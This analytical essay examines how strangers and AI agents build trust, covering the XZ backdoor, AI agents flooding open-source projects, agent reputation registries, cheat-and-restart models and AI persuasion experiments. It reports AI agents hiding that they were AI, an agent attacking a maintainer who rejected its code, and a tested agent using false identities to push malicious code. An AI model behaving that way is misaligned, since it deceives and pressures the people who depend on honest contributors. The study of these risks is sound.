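Collin had better evidence about Jia Tan than the engineer's bank had about her from her small loans. Jia Tan did useful work for 14 months before Collin granted the right to approve changes, and then held that right for almost another 14 months before using it to add the hidden malicious code. Cox thinks some changes in mid-2023 may have been preparation, but they looked innocent at the time. The long record showed that Jia Tan was a capable programmer, but it did not prove good intent, because an attacker waiting for the right moment does the same work as an honest maintainer.

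Jia Tan probably relied on pressure as well as good work. Between April and June 2022, two users using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and then urged Collin to hand the project to somebody else. Cox thinks both were probably fake identities that the attacker used to get Jia Tan more control, and that the pressure worked. But the pressure may only have hastened a decision Collin was already considering. He wrote on 19 May that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future, nearly three weeks before either user called for a new maintainer.

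Collin's reason was that he could not keep up with the work alone. This is another weakness in premise 2, the claim that people rely on a track record. Someone who badly needs help may accept a shorter record than someone who can wait.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that an AI agent under test had used false identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused.

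### Kai Gritun's two weeks

On 1 February 2026, an AI agent named Kai Gritun opened an account on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Within two weeks it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, and maintainers had merged several of them. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that these included changes to Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two tools for programmers. The agent did not tell those projects that it was an AI.

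The agent was more open when it looked for further work. Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program and works for the security company Socket, received an email in which it introduced itself as autonomous and mentioned "6+ merged PRs" (pull requests) at OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Apostol reports that Kai Gritun emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and cited its merged proposals as proof of competence. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's warning that agents making huge numbers of proposals could help set up future attacks on important software.

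The merged proposals gave the agent a track record and the beginnings of a reputation, since it could show Lawson work that other maintainers had accepted. But a merged proposal gives its author no authority over a project and no right to approve anything, and the maintainers of Nx could examine the agent's next proposal as closely as its first.

Kai Gritun first succeeded much sooner than Jia Tan, who waited three months for Collin to merge a change. But Kai Gritun sent 103 proposals to 95 projects, barely more than one each, so few maintainers saw enough of the agent's work to judge whether they could rely on it. Jia Tan spent 14 months on one project and got the right to approve changes there. Kai Gritun's volume of proposals alone did not earn it the same right, but two weeks is too short to show what an agent could achieve by working patiently on a single project.

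The XZ attack took more than two years of skilled work, which most criminals would find too expensive. If AI can do that work cheaply, one attacker could contribute helpfully to a hundred projects at once and wait for any of them to make the attacker a maintainer.

### Why easy contributions are weaker evidence

Proposing a change to an open-source project used to require learning how the project worked, writing the change and explaining it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argues that this effort filtered out most people who did not care about the project. AI can now produce a plausible proposal in seconds, but a human still takes about as long as before to review it.

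A good proposal is evidence about its author only if a worse contributor would have been less likely to make it. Suppose a maintainer wants to distinguish committed newcomers, who understand their changes and will help to fix them later, from careless ones. Let *a* be the chance that a committed newcomer's proposal passes review, and *b* the chance that a careless newcomer's does. If the odds that a newcomer is committed start at *S* and the maintainer wants them to reach *T*, the newcomer needs about

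*n* = ln(*T* ÷ *S*) ÷ ln(*a* ÷ *b*)

successful proposals in a row.

For example, suppose that half of newcomers are committed, and that 90 percent of committed newcomers' proposals pass, compared with 30 percent of careless newcomers' proposals. After three successes, a maintainer can be 95 percent confident that a newcomer is committed. If AI raises the careless newcomers' success rate to 80 percent, the maintainer needs to see 25 successes. If AI also attracts so many careless newcomers that only one in ten is committed, the maintainer needs to see 44.

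For a patient attacker like Jia Tan, *b* equals *a*, so no number of successes changes the odds.

AI might write 25 proposals in less time than a person once took to write three, so a longer record need not take longer to produce, but it does take longer to review. Suppose 20 newcomers are building records at a project whose maintainers can spend ten hours a week reviewing their proposals, and each proposal takes two hours to review. The maintainers will need 12 weeks if each newcomer needs three proposals and 100 weeks if each needs 25, however fast the proposals arrive.

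This supports premise 5, that trust is a serial bottleneck which extra workers can't shorten, but for a different reason than the engineer's loan does. Her bank had to wait for the loan to fall due, whereas these newcomers are waiting for somebody's attention. Extra copies of an AI would lengthen the queue if they all sent proposals, but might shorten it if maintainers trusted them to do some of the reviewing.

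Automated checks can also save reviewers' time. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a popular program for transferring data, spend no time on a proposal until it has passed all 200 of the project's checks. Proposals have therefore not become a problem for curl.

The weaker evidence also matters less when maintainers decide what to merge than when they decide whom to promote. If 80 percent of careless newcomers' proposals really are good enough to pass, the project gets more usable code than before, and maintainers can judge each change without knowing much about its author.

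### What has happened to the evidence so far

Reports of security flaws are harder to check automatically than code, and they did cause trouble for curl's maintainers, who used to pay people for finding real vulnerabilities. Chiang reports that more than 15 percent of submissions were genuine in earlier years, but fewer than 5 percent from 2025 onwards. Maintainers therefore had to read over 20 reports on average to find one real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. The project's lead developer blamed much of the decline on AI and ended the payments in January 2026.

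Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, that some projects now get hundreds of reports at once, whereas a popular project used to get two or three a week. He suggested that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. Even at two hours each, 200 reports would take one person ten weeks of full-time work.

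Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for proposals that maintainers had marked as AI "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated material, and found 1,786. The monthly number was no higher than five until the late summer of 2025, but it reached 342 in May 2026 and stayed above 300 through July. Maintainers merged very few of these proposals.

These counts don't show how common the problem is. Only 76 of the projects had marked any proposals this way, and two of those accounted for more than 40 percent of the total. Other maintainers may reject such proposals without labelling them, and some of the increase may come from wider use of the label. A maintainer who writes "slop" may also be wrong about whether AI was involved.

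Raskin and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects in which the share of proposals that maintainers merged fell in 2025, with a larger drop for one-time contributors than for others. Maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers, as the calculation above predicts, or strangers' proposals may have become worse.

### Caps on what strangers can send

GitHub gave projects several new ways to limit contributions from outsiders in 2026.

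| Date | What a project can now do |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn off proposals, or accept them only from people who already have the right to change the code |
| 17 June | Cap the number of proposals that any other user may have open at once |
| 29 June | Let only people with the right to change the code open reports of problems |
| 28 October | Exempt users from the cap if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their work |

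Some maintainers welcomed the cap. Nicholas Tindle, who works on the AI agent project AutoGPT, told GitHub that the cap had helped his team want to review proposals again.

The cap would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, which sent most of the 95 projects only one proposal. GitHub concedes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a per-project cap does nothing about someone who spreads proposals over hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring ways to catch such users. The cap also would not stop most of the people in Raskin and colleagues' study, in which 1,074 accounts made 1,786 proposals. The typical account made only one, although the most active made 52.

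The exemption for old accounts is a waiting period, like a lender's rule that a firm must have three years of financial records. It delays newcomers, but anyone can open a hundred accounts at once and let them age together. Waiting is easy for a person and even easier for an AI. Merged work is better evidence because a maintainer has at least checked it, though Jia Tan would have qualified on either account age or merged work.

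### Invitations and vouching

Other projects replaced open access with invitations. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began to require a discussion before accepting a newcomer's code. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also wrote *Vouch* (2026), which can automatically close proposals from anyone a trusted project member has not vouched for. Members can also "denounce" users, which blocks them from contributing.

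Like Norman's introduction in the dress trade, a vouch lets a newcomer start with somebody else's standing. Both lead only to a trial, since a vouch just gets maintainers to read the newcomer's proposals. But Norman was asking for a favour, while a maintainer can add a name to a list in seconds.

Hashimoto's system also lets projects read each other's lists, so a contributor who has earned trust in one project can have it in many others immediately. This spreads mistakes as well. Suppose a project accepts anyone who appears on any of ten other lists, and each of those ten has a 5 percent chance of vouching for a particular swindler. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one lets the swindler in is

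1 − 0.95¹⁰,

or about 40 percent. The project could require two vouches instead, which would reduce the risk to about 9 percent but also keep out more honest newcomers.

Getting a vouch may be harder for an AI than for a person. Chiang cites a website that tracks the policies of 221 large projects, 24 of which ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts, also refuses submissions from AI agents. When its maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected one in February 2026, the agent reportedly published a blog post attacking him, then apologised the next day.

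A good record can't get an AI past a rule that excludes it for being an AI. The agent could hide what it is, as Kai Gritun did at some projects, but a maintainer who found out would have a reason to distrust the rest of its record. Concealment may be common, since contributors disclosed their use of AI for only 14 percent of the proposals in Raskin and colleagues' study.

AI-generated work has an easier start when it comes from people the maintainers know. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI began using AI models to look for flaws in open-source software. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits reports making 64 proposals and filing 51 reports across 19 projects in the first week. That is more proposals per project than Kai Gritun made, but the firm's engineers had worked with the maintainers and could help them sort real flaws from false alarms. The firm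 lent the models its reputation, much as Google lent its credit to Fluidstack.

### Who may approve a change

The caps, invitations and vouches determine whose proposals a maintainer will look at. None of them lets a newcomer approve changes. For example, a user on GitHub's list of exempt contributors can make more proposals than other outsiders but still needs a maintainer to merge them.

Chiang therefore argues that the new limits deal with the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. Attackers who plant malicious code in widely used software mostly do it through people or accounts the project already trusts, as Jia Tan did, so a barrier against strangers doesn't stop them.

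A project can protect itself more directly by limiting what any one trusted person can do alone. As co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone else's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Requiring a second person to approve every change would have made the attack harder. It might still have succeeded, because Jia Tan hid the malicious code in test files that reviewers seldom read closely. The rule also requires a second person with time to review changes, and Collin had promoted Jia Tan because he had nobody else to help.

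## Ratings for AI agents that trade under replaceable names

When Andres Freund exposed the XZ attack, the name Jia Tan lost a reputation built over more than two years. Whoever used the name could open a new account the same day. Jia Tan was a replaceable identity, a name or account that its owner can drop after misconduct and easily replace. AI agents can have replaceable identities too, and software can create them by the thousand. This weakens the usual reason for caring about a reputation, which is that a bad one stays with its owner.

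Online markets faced this problem long before AI agents did, so their experience is a good place to start.

### What an established name was worth on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale. Each listing showed the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively. A seller with a bad score could register again under a new name but started from zero, and for the first 30 days eBay displayed a picture of sunglasses beside the new name.

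At least 15 earlier studies had tried to measure what a good score was worth, with inconsistent results. Sellers with good scores may also have better goods or write better descriptions, so their higher prices don't prove that buyers pay for the score. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran an experiment to separate the effect of the score from these other differences. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established postcard dealer with an extremely high score. He put together matched pairs of lots of old postcards. In each pair, he sold one lot, picked at random, under his usual name and the other under a new name with no history. The web pages were similar, and billing, payment and shipping were the same.

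Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, a difference of 8.1 percent of the selling price. Selling under new names therefore cost Swanson some money, much as prepayment costs a new poultry importer, but it didn't mean waiting years to sell anything. The discount might be far larger for goods that could ruin the buyer, as the median price in an earlier sample of eBay sales was less than $15.

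In a smaller experiment, new sellers with one or two negative ratings did no worse than new sellers with none, which surprised the researchers. Buyers may already have expected trouble from any new seller.

An eBay buyer could also go to court in an extreme case, but a buyer on Agora, an online market for illegal drugs, could not. For *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, Janetos and Tilly (2017) collected about 572,000 reviews of 1,482 Agora sellers from 2014 and 2015. Among sellers with many reviews, those with high ratings charged 20 percent more than those with low ratings. Among new sellers, the rating made no difference to the price, as we would expect if buyers knew that a few reviews are weak evidence. Sellers with low ratings were also more likely to leave the market, though some may have come back under other names.

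### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled what happens when anyone can change names for free. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each player can see what the other has done under its current name. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

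If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. Cheating then earns 1 extra in that round but leads to punishment in the next. This no longer works when new names are free, because a cheater can return each round as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well, and earn 2 every time.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means they cooperate while established players cheat them, in order to become established themselves. A newcomer who meets an established player therefore loses 1, and earns 1 per round after that. If an established player cheats another and changes its name, it gains an extra 1 today, but tomorrow it loses 1 instead of earning 1, which leaves it 2 worse off that day. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game tomorrow.

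These dues fall on honest newcomers too, although they have done nothing wrong. The dues are also wasteful, because a newcomer and an established player earn only 1 between them instead of 2. Trusting newcomers until they misbehaved would be better, but Friedman and Resnick prove that if there are many players, and a few are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium can achieve much more cooperation than the one with dues.

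The engineer's bank made her wait because it wanted to learn what she was like. Dues are meant to stop people from cheating and then switching to a new name. A cheat has to lose about as much in dues as cheating would bring in, but dues don't have to take time. Newcomers could pay an entry fee instead, and others could then trust them at once. Agora, for example, charged about $500 to open a seller's account. Friedman and Resnick object that fees keep out people who would gain only a little from taking part. A $500 fee also won't deter anyone who expects to steal $100,000.

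Their other proposal is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer checks each person's identity and gives them one name per market that doesn't reveal it. Someone who ruins that name's reputation can't get another name in that market. For AI agents, the issuer would have to certify the person or company behind the agent, because an agent can have any number of copies. A new agent would then start with its owner's record, good or bad.

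### A public registry for AI agents

In August 2025 developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard meant to help AI agents decide whether to deal with unfamiliar agents. It uses blockchains, public records that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls them. The programs that implement it have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, since early February.

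The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does. The reputation registry holds the scores others have given the agent. The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

Anyone can register an agent without proving who they are, and an owner can transfer an agent's identity to someone else. Because scores stay with the identity, a newcomer could buy a good record, as firms do in Tadelis's model of the trade in names.

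The validation registry could do the most to replace a long history, because a customer who can check an agent's work directly has less need to know its past. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026, so anyone who looked up an agent there had to rely on its description and scores.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October 2026. Most of these are probably not working agents. Xiong and colleagues examined the roughly 173,000 identities registered on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The number of identities is also a poor measure of how much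 people use the ratings. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that BNB Smart Chain had 62 percent of all identities but only 2 percent of the feedback.

### Who left the ratings?

On eBay, only people who had completed an auction together could rate each other. Under ERC-8004, any account can rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's registered owner or operator, and reviewers don't have to show that they ever did business with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of the ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

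The ban on rating one's own agent is also weak, because the registry has no means of identifying who controls the other accounts. Xiong and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were connected. A new account needs someone to send it some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so they traced each reviewer's first funding to its origin and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and examined those that remained.

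| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no valid ratings | Median cost of leaving one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

Agents on Ethereum kept more of their ratings because flagged reviewers had written only 41 percent of the ratings there, compared with more than 90 percent on the other two blockchains.

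A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls all the accounts, since a company might fund accounts for many independent customers. But the reviewers in the largest groups also rated many agents one after another, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than the opinions of separate customers. Even if some of the flagged ratings are genuine, a customer has no easy way to tell which.

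Honest scores can be hard to use too, because the standard doesn't fix a scale. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries recorded an agent's revenue in dollars, so averaging all these numbers together gives a meaningless result.

Little money was at stake in this market. On Base, the researchers could attribute only about 70 cents in payments to the median agent. The registry is therefore poor evidence about how an AI might win a large contract. It does show that a system can produce tens of thousands of records within months without giving anyone much reason to trust the agents they describe.

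### Limiting what false praise can win

Zhang and colleagues cite these findings as the reason for AgentValve, their proposal for limiting how much money a buyer can lose to an agent with false ratings. Each participant sets a limit on how much it trusts certain others. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller, with enough unused trust at every step. The payment reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good report releases it, and a bad one uses it up.

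Suppose two honest agents each trust a swindler with $10, and no other honest agent trusts him at all. He can invent 10,000 names that vouch for each other, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two agents who trust him. Honest buyers can therefore never have more than $20 at risk with him at one time. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

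AgentValve works like Norman's introduction in the dress trade, except that each introduction has a dollar limit. A newcomer with no connections can pay a fee for a first link and start right away. But the system can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a swindler, so the same limits apply to both. Even a brilliant new agent could not take a $20 million contract until others had extended it $20 million of trust, and whoever extended that trust would face the same question as the engineer's bank.

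### When does it pay to cheat and start again?

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice from the agent's side. They describe its reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level, *F*, measures how good its ratings are. The record's maturity, *M*, measures how much evidence supports them, with recent dealings counting for more. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent, *v*(*F*, *M*). In the paper's numerical examples,

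*v*(*F*, *M*) = √(*F* × *M*).

An agent with an *F* of 0.9 and an *M* of 0.4 gets 60 percent of the most business any agent could have. With equally good ratings but an *M* of 0.01, it would get less than 10 percent.

In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or take its customers' money and start again with almost no reputation. In the paper's baseline case, an honest agent earns 6 percent of the business it handles, while a dishonest one can take 70 percent.

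Suppose the most business an agent can have is $10,000 a week, so the agent with the mature record handles $6,000. Honest work earns it $360 a week, if we ignore its costs. Cheating would bring in $4,200, which is $3,840 more than it would have earned that week. Getting started under a new name costs $500. Its weekly income then climbs steadily from almost nothing back to $360 over *T* weeks, so while it is rebuilding it loses $180 a week on average. If the agent also forfeits a stake of *S*, which is collateral it put up in advance, its net gain from cheating is

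$3,840 − $500 − ($180 × *T*) − *S*.

| Time to rebuild the reputation | Future income lost | Net gain from cheating without a stake | Stake needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | $9,360 | −$6,020 | None |
| 20 weeks | $3,600 | −$260 | None |
| 10 weeks | $1,800 | $1,540 | $1,540 |
| 2 weeks | $360 | $2,980 | $2,980 |

The agent is much better off staying honest if it needs a year to rebuild its reputation, but if it needs less than about 19 weeks, it does better by repeatedly cheating and rebuilding.

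The quicker an agent can earn a good reputation, the less it loses by destroying one. Customers who understand this should give less weight to a reputation that took two weeks to build than to one that took a year, even if both agents have behaved perfectly so far. This makes it harder for an AI to get around the wait for trust by building its own record faster than a person can.

An agent's temptation to cheat depends more on how many jobs it needs to rebuild its reputation than on how many weeks that takes. Suppose the agent became ten times faster and did ten times as many jobs a week, each for the same fee. If it still needed the same number of jobs to rebuild its reputation, it would finish in a tenth of the time but give up just as much income. It would be no more tempted to cheat, as long as it never held more of its customers' money at once than before. Speed is harmful if it lets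 the agent win back customers' trust after fewer jobs. False ratings have the same effect, so an agent would have less to fear from losing its reputation under a rating system as easy to fool as the one on Base. Customers could respond by demanding longer records, as they do in Pei's model when all sellers become faster.

### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

A good reputation brings in future business, which gives the agent a reason to stay honest. It also leads customers to entrust more money to the agent, so there is more to steal. Gatta and colleagues show that either effect can be stronger.

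The comparison is simplest if reputations change very slowly and there is no stake. If the agent values a dollar one period later at β dollars, all its honest fees, from now on, are worth

*f* ÷ (1 − β)

times the business it handles in one period, where *f* is its fee. With a fee of 6 percent and a β of 0.95, this comes to 120 percent of one period's business. That is more than the 70 percent it could steal, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. With a β of 0.9 it comes to only 60 percent, and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. The bank that raises the engineer's credit limit each time she repays faces the same risk.

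A fast agent's one advantage here is that future business can give it a stronger incentive to behave well. If customers arrive more often, the next fee comes sooner, so the agent discounts it less and β is closer to 1.

The penalty also depends on what happens to the old record. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model on a computer, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations if the agent could keep its old name, with a worse rating but a long history, than if it had to start again. One bad mark on a long record may harm the agent less than starting again would. A market should therefore make new names expensive and ensure that serious misconduct destroys the value of the old one.

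### Escrow lets strangers trade at once

In an escrow arrangement, the buyer pays a third party, who passes the money on only when the work is done. In the example above, an agent that never held the $4,200 would gain nothing by disappearing. A customer could then hire it on its first day without knowing its past.

Buyers on Agora paid the market, which kept the money until they confirmed that the drugs had arrived or until several weeks had passed. This replaced the need to trust each seller with a need to trust the people who ran the market. In March 2015 the people who ran a rival market, Evolution, suddenly closed it and took the money they were holding for its users.

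A program on a blockchain can hold the money instead. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, a client deposits payment for a job, an agent submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client. This removes the operator who might steal the deposits, but both sides have to trust the evaluator, who must also be able to judge the work before payment is due. An evaluator who had tested Jia Tan's contributions to XZ Utils for a week would probably have approved them all, including the hidden backdoor.

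Escrow also delays the seller's income and takes effort to arrange. It was available on eBay, but people seldom used it, perhaps because it wasn't worth the trouble for a $15 item. Buyers normally paid first and relied on the seller's rating.

### What a stake costs, and what it can't cover

An agent can also post a stake in place of a record, as a borrower can post collateral. In the example with a ten-week rebuilding time, a stake just over $1,540 would keep the agent honest. If the agent could otherwise earn 10 percent a year on that money, the stake would cost it about $3 a week, compared with its $360 in fees.

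Stakes are much more expensive when results take a long time to appear, because the money stays locked up until the customer knows whether the work was good. If that takes a day, the agent can use the same $1,540 to back a new job every day. A stake that backs a promise to pay rent for ten years is locked up for all ten, and the agent gives up earnings at least equal to the stake. The stake still lets the deal begin before the outcome is known.

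Like prepayment, a stake is possible only for a newcomer that already has the money or a rich owner. Gatta and colleagues found that a stake can also lead an honest agent to put less effort into its work. In their model, the stake rises with the amount of business, so winning more customers ties up more money and makes growth less profitable. They therefore recommend setting the stake no higher than is needed to prevent cheating.

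Escrow and stakes are little help if nobody can measure the damage. Suppose a company pays an agent $50 to tidy up its customer database, and the agent deletes it. Escrow returns the $50, though the data may have been worth $100,000. A stake of $100,000 would cover the loss if the company could prove what the data was worth and that the agent was to blame. But if the agent secretly copied the database for a competitor, the company might not find out for years, and would then struggle to tell how many customers it had lost because of the theft. So even with escrow or a stake, the company has reason to ask who is behind the agent and what happened to others who trusted it with their data.

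## Strangers who win trust by conversation

An AI without a record, a guarantor or a stake might still talk people into trusting it. If that worked for large deals, a few days of conversation could replace years of dealings, which would cast doubt on premise 2, that people rely on a track record.

### A week of text messages

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI could win a stranger's trust. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend people online, then persuade them to put money into fake investments.

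Thirty-two volunteers, mostly from one university's community, started the experiment, and 22 finished it. Each exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI system. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training.

At the end of the week, the volunteers filled out standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The AI scored higher on overall trust, and a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred if people trusted both partners equally. The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI's lead on reliability, which is closer to what a bank wants to know about a borrower, was not statistically significant.

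On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers and the human partners 18 percent, or about ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, which may explain part of the gap. The numbers are also very small. On an exact two-sided test for paired answers, the difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

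The AI may have won largely by listening. Volunteers sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages, and one praised it as a very good listener. A person could listen just as well to one friend, but an AI can listen to thousands of people at once. Gressel and colleagues point out that real criminals have months of practice and might have done better than the university staff.

Installing an app risks very little, but victims of the real fraud often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some people will trust a stranger with that much money after weeks or months of messages. To win that trust, the criminals forge a track record of profits as well as building a friendship. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, who said that senior staff take over when it is time to ask for large sums. The insiders considered that stage too important to automate.

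### A pound for Save the Children

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 6.0 points further than debaters who had competed at world championship level, although the debaters could win £1,000 bonuses. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied its replies, the AI still moved people 4.1 points further.

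The AI's advantage came from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A loan officer who can check an applicant's claims after the conversation is in a better position than someone who has to react during it.

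In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation of about ten minutes. Some talked to a fundraising AI, some to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity, and some to an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with the last group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to the fundraising AI gave 21.3 pence more. That makes the fundraising AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

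Raising £20 million at 21.3 pence per conversation would take about 94 million conversations, more than the number of people in Britain. The £1 limit biases this calculation against the AI, since some people might have given more. But the canvassers' company had raised about £36.50 per donor in its normal work for the charity, so the experiment involved far less money than even ordinary fundraising.

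The donors also didn't have to trust the AI much, because their money went to Save the Children, a well-known charity, and nothing the AI did afterwards could change what happened to the money. The engineer, by contrast, would be asking the bank to rely on her conduct for years.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect of the earlier conversation on donations. Among people who rated the policies again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading wouldn't matter if the listener signed a contract on the spot, but it would matter more in a process like California's eight-month review of Waymo's application. A persuader could keep talking throughout the review, but the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain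 the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Experienced salespeople, or people the listener already knew, might have competed better with the AI.

### When people know that AI is involved

An AI that wants a bank loan could not easily pass as human, because banks check borrowers' identities. It therefore matters whether people still trust an AI after learning that it is one.

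Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in all of them people trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 percent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Assurances that a human had reviewed the AI's work did not prevent the drop. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so hiding it is risky for anyone who needs a long relationship.

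In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the effect. They asked 130 people to imagine a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Some said that it was not yet common practice, that the manager was avoiding her own work, or that it seemed insincere. A further experiment and a replication supported the idea that such concerns reduce trust. If an important concern is that the practice is uncommon, the loss of trust may shrink as using AI becomes normal.

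Other researchers have found similar effects, but not in every setting. A preregistered experiment with 547 people by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a clear "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write. In news, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust but one-line disclosures did not. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the effect in advertising was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples. Disclosure can even help when readers already suspect AI. In an experiment with research abstracts described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), it settled readers' suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy.

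Most of these experiments measure trust in a person or company that uses AI, which may differ from trust in an AI that acts for itself. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) summarises an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues that comes closer to measuring the second kind of trust. People played economic games and cooperated less when they knew that the other player was a GPT model.

Knowing that AI wrote an argument does not seem to make it less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies shifted readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labeling the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference, although almost 95 percent of readers who saw a label believed it.

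These results are compatible, because a reader can judge an argument without trusting its author. If the engineer argues that the city needs another factory, the loan officer can examine her reasons. But if she promises to repay $20 million, the value of that promise depends entirely on what she does later. Persuasive skill should therefore help an AI more with arguments than with promises.

### Personal and institutional trust

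Trust in these experiments was personal, as each person decided alone about their own phone, opinion or pound. A bank or a large buyer extends institutional trust, which requires its employees to follow certain rules first. Typically, one employee meets the applicant, another checks the records, and someone more senior approves the deal. The organisation may also demand collateral.

An applicant who charms the loan officer has passed only the first step. If the officer recommends the loan with probability *p*, and a committee that sees only the file then approves it with probability *q*, the applicant's chance is

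*p* × *q*.

Suppose an ordinary newcomer has an 18 percent chance of convincing the officer and a persuasive AI has a 46 percent chance, as with the phone apps. If the committee approves 5 percent of recommended applicants who have no record, the newcomer's chance of a loan is 0.9 percent and the AI's is 2.3 percent. Even an AI that convinced every officer would get a loan only 5 percent of the time.

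A fast AI could apply to 50 banks at once. If each bank had a 2.3 percent chance of approving it and they decided independently, its chance of at least one loan would be 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or about 69 percent. But the banks would all see the same empty credit file, so they would tend to refuse for the same reason.

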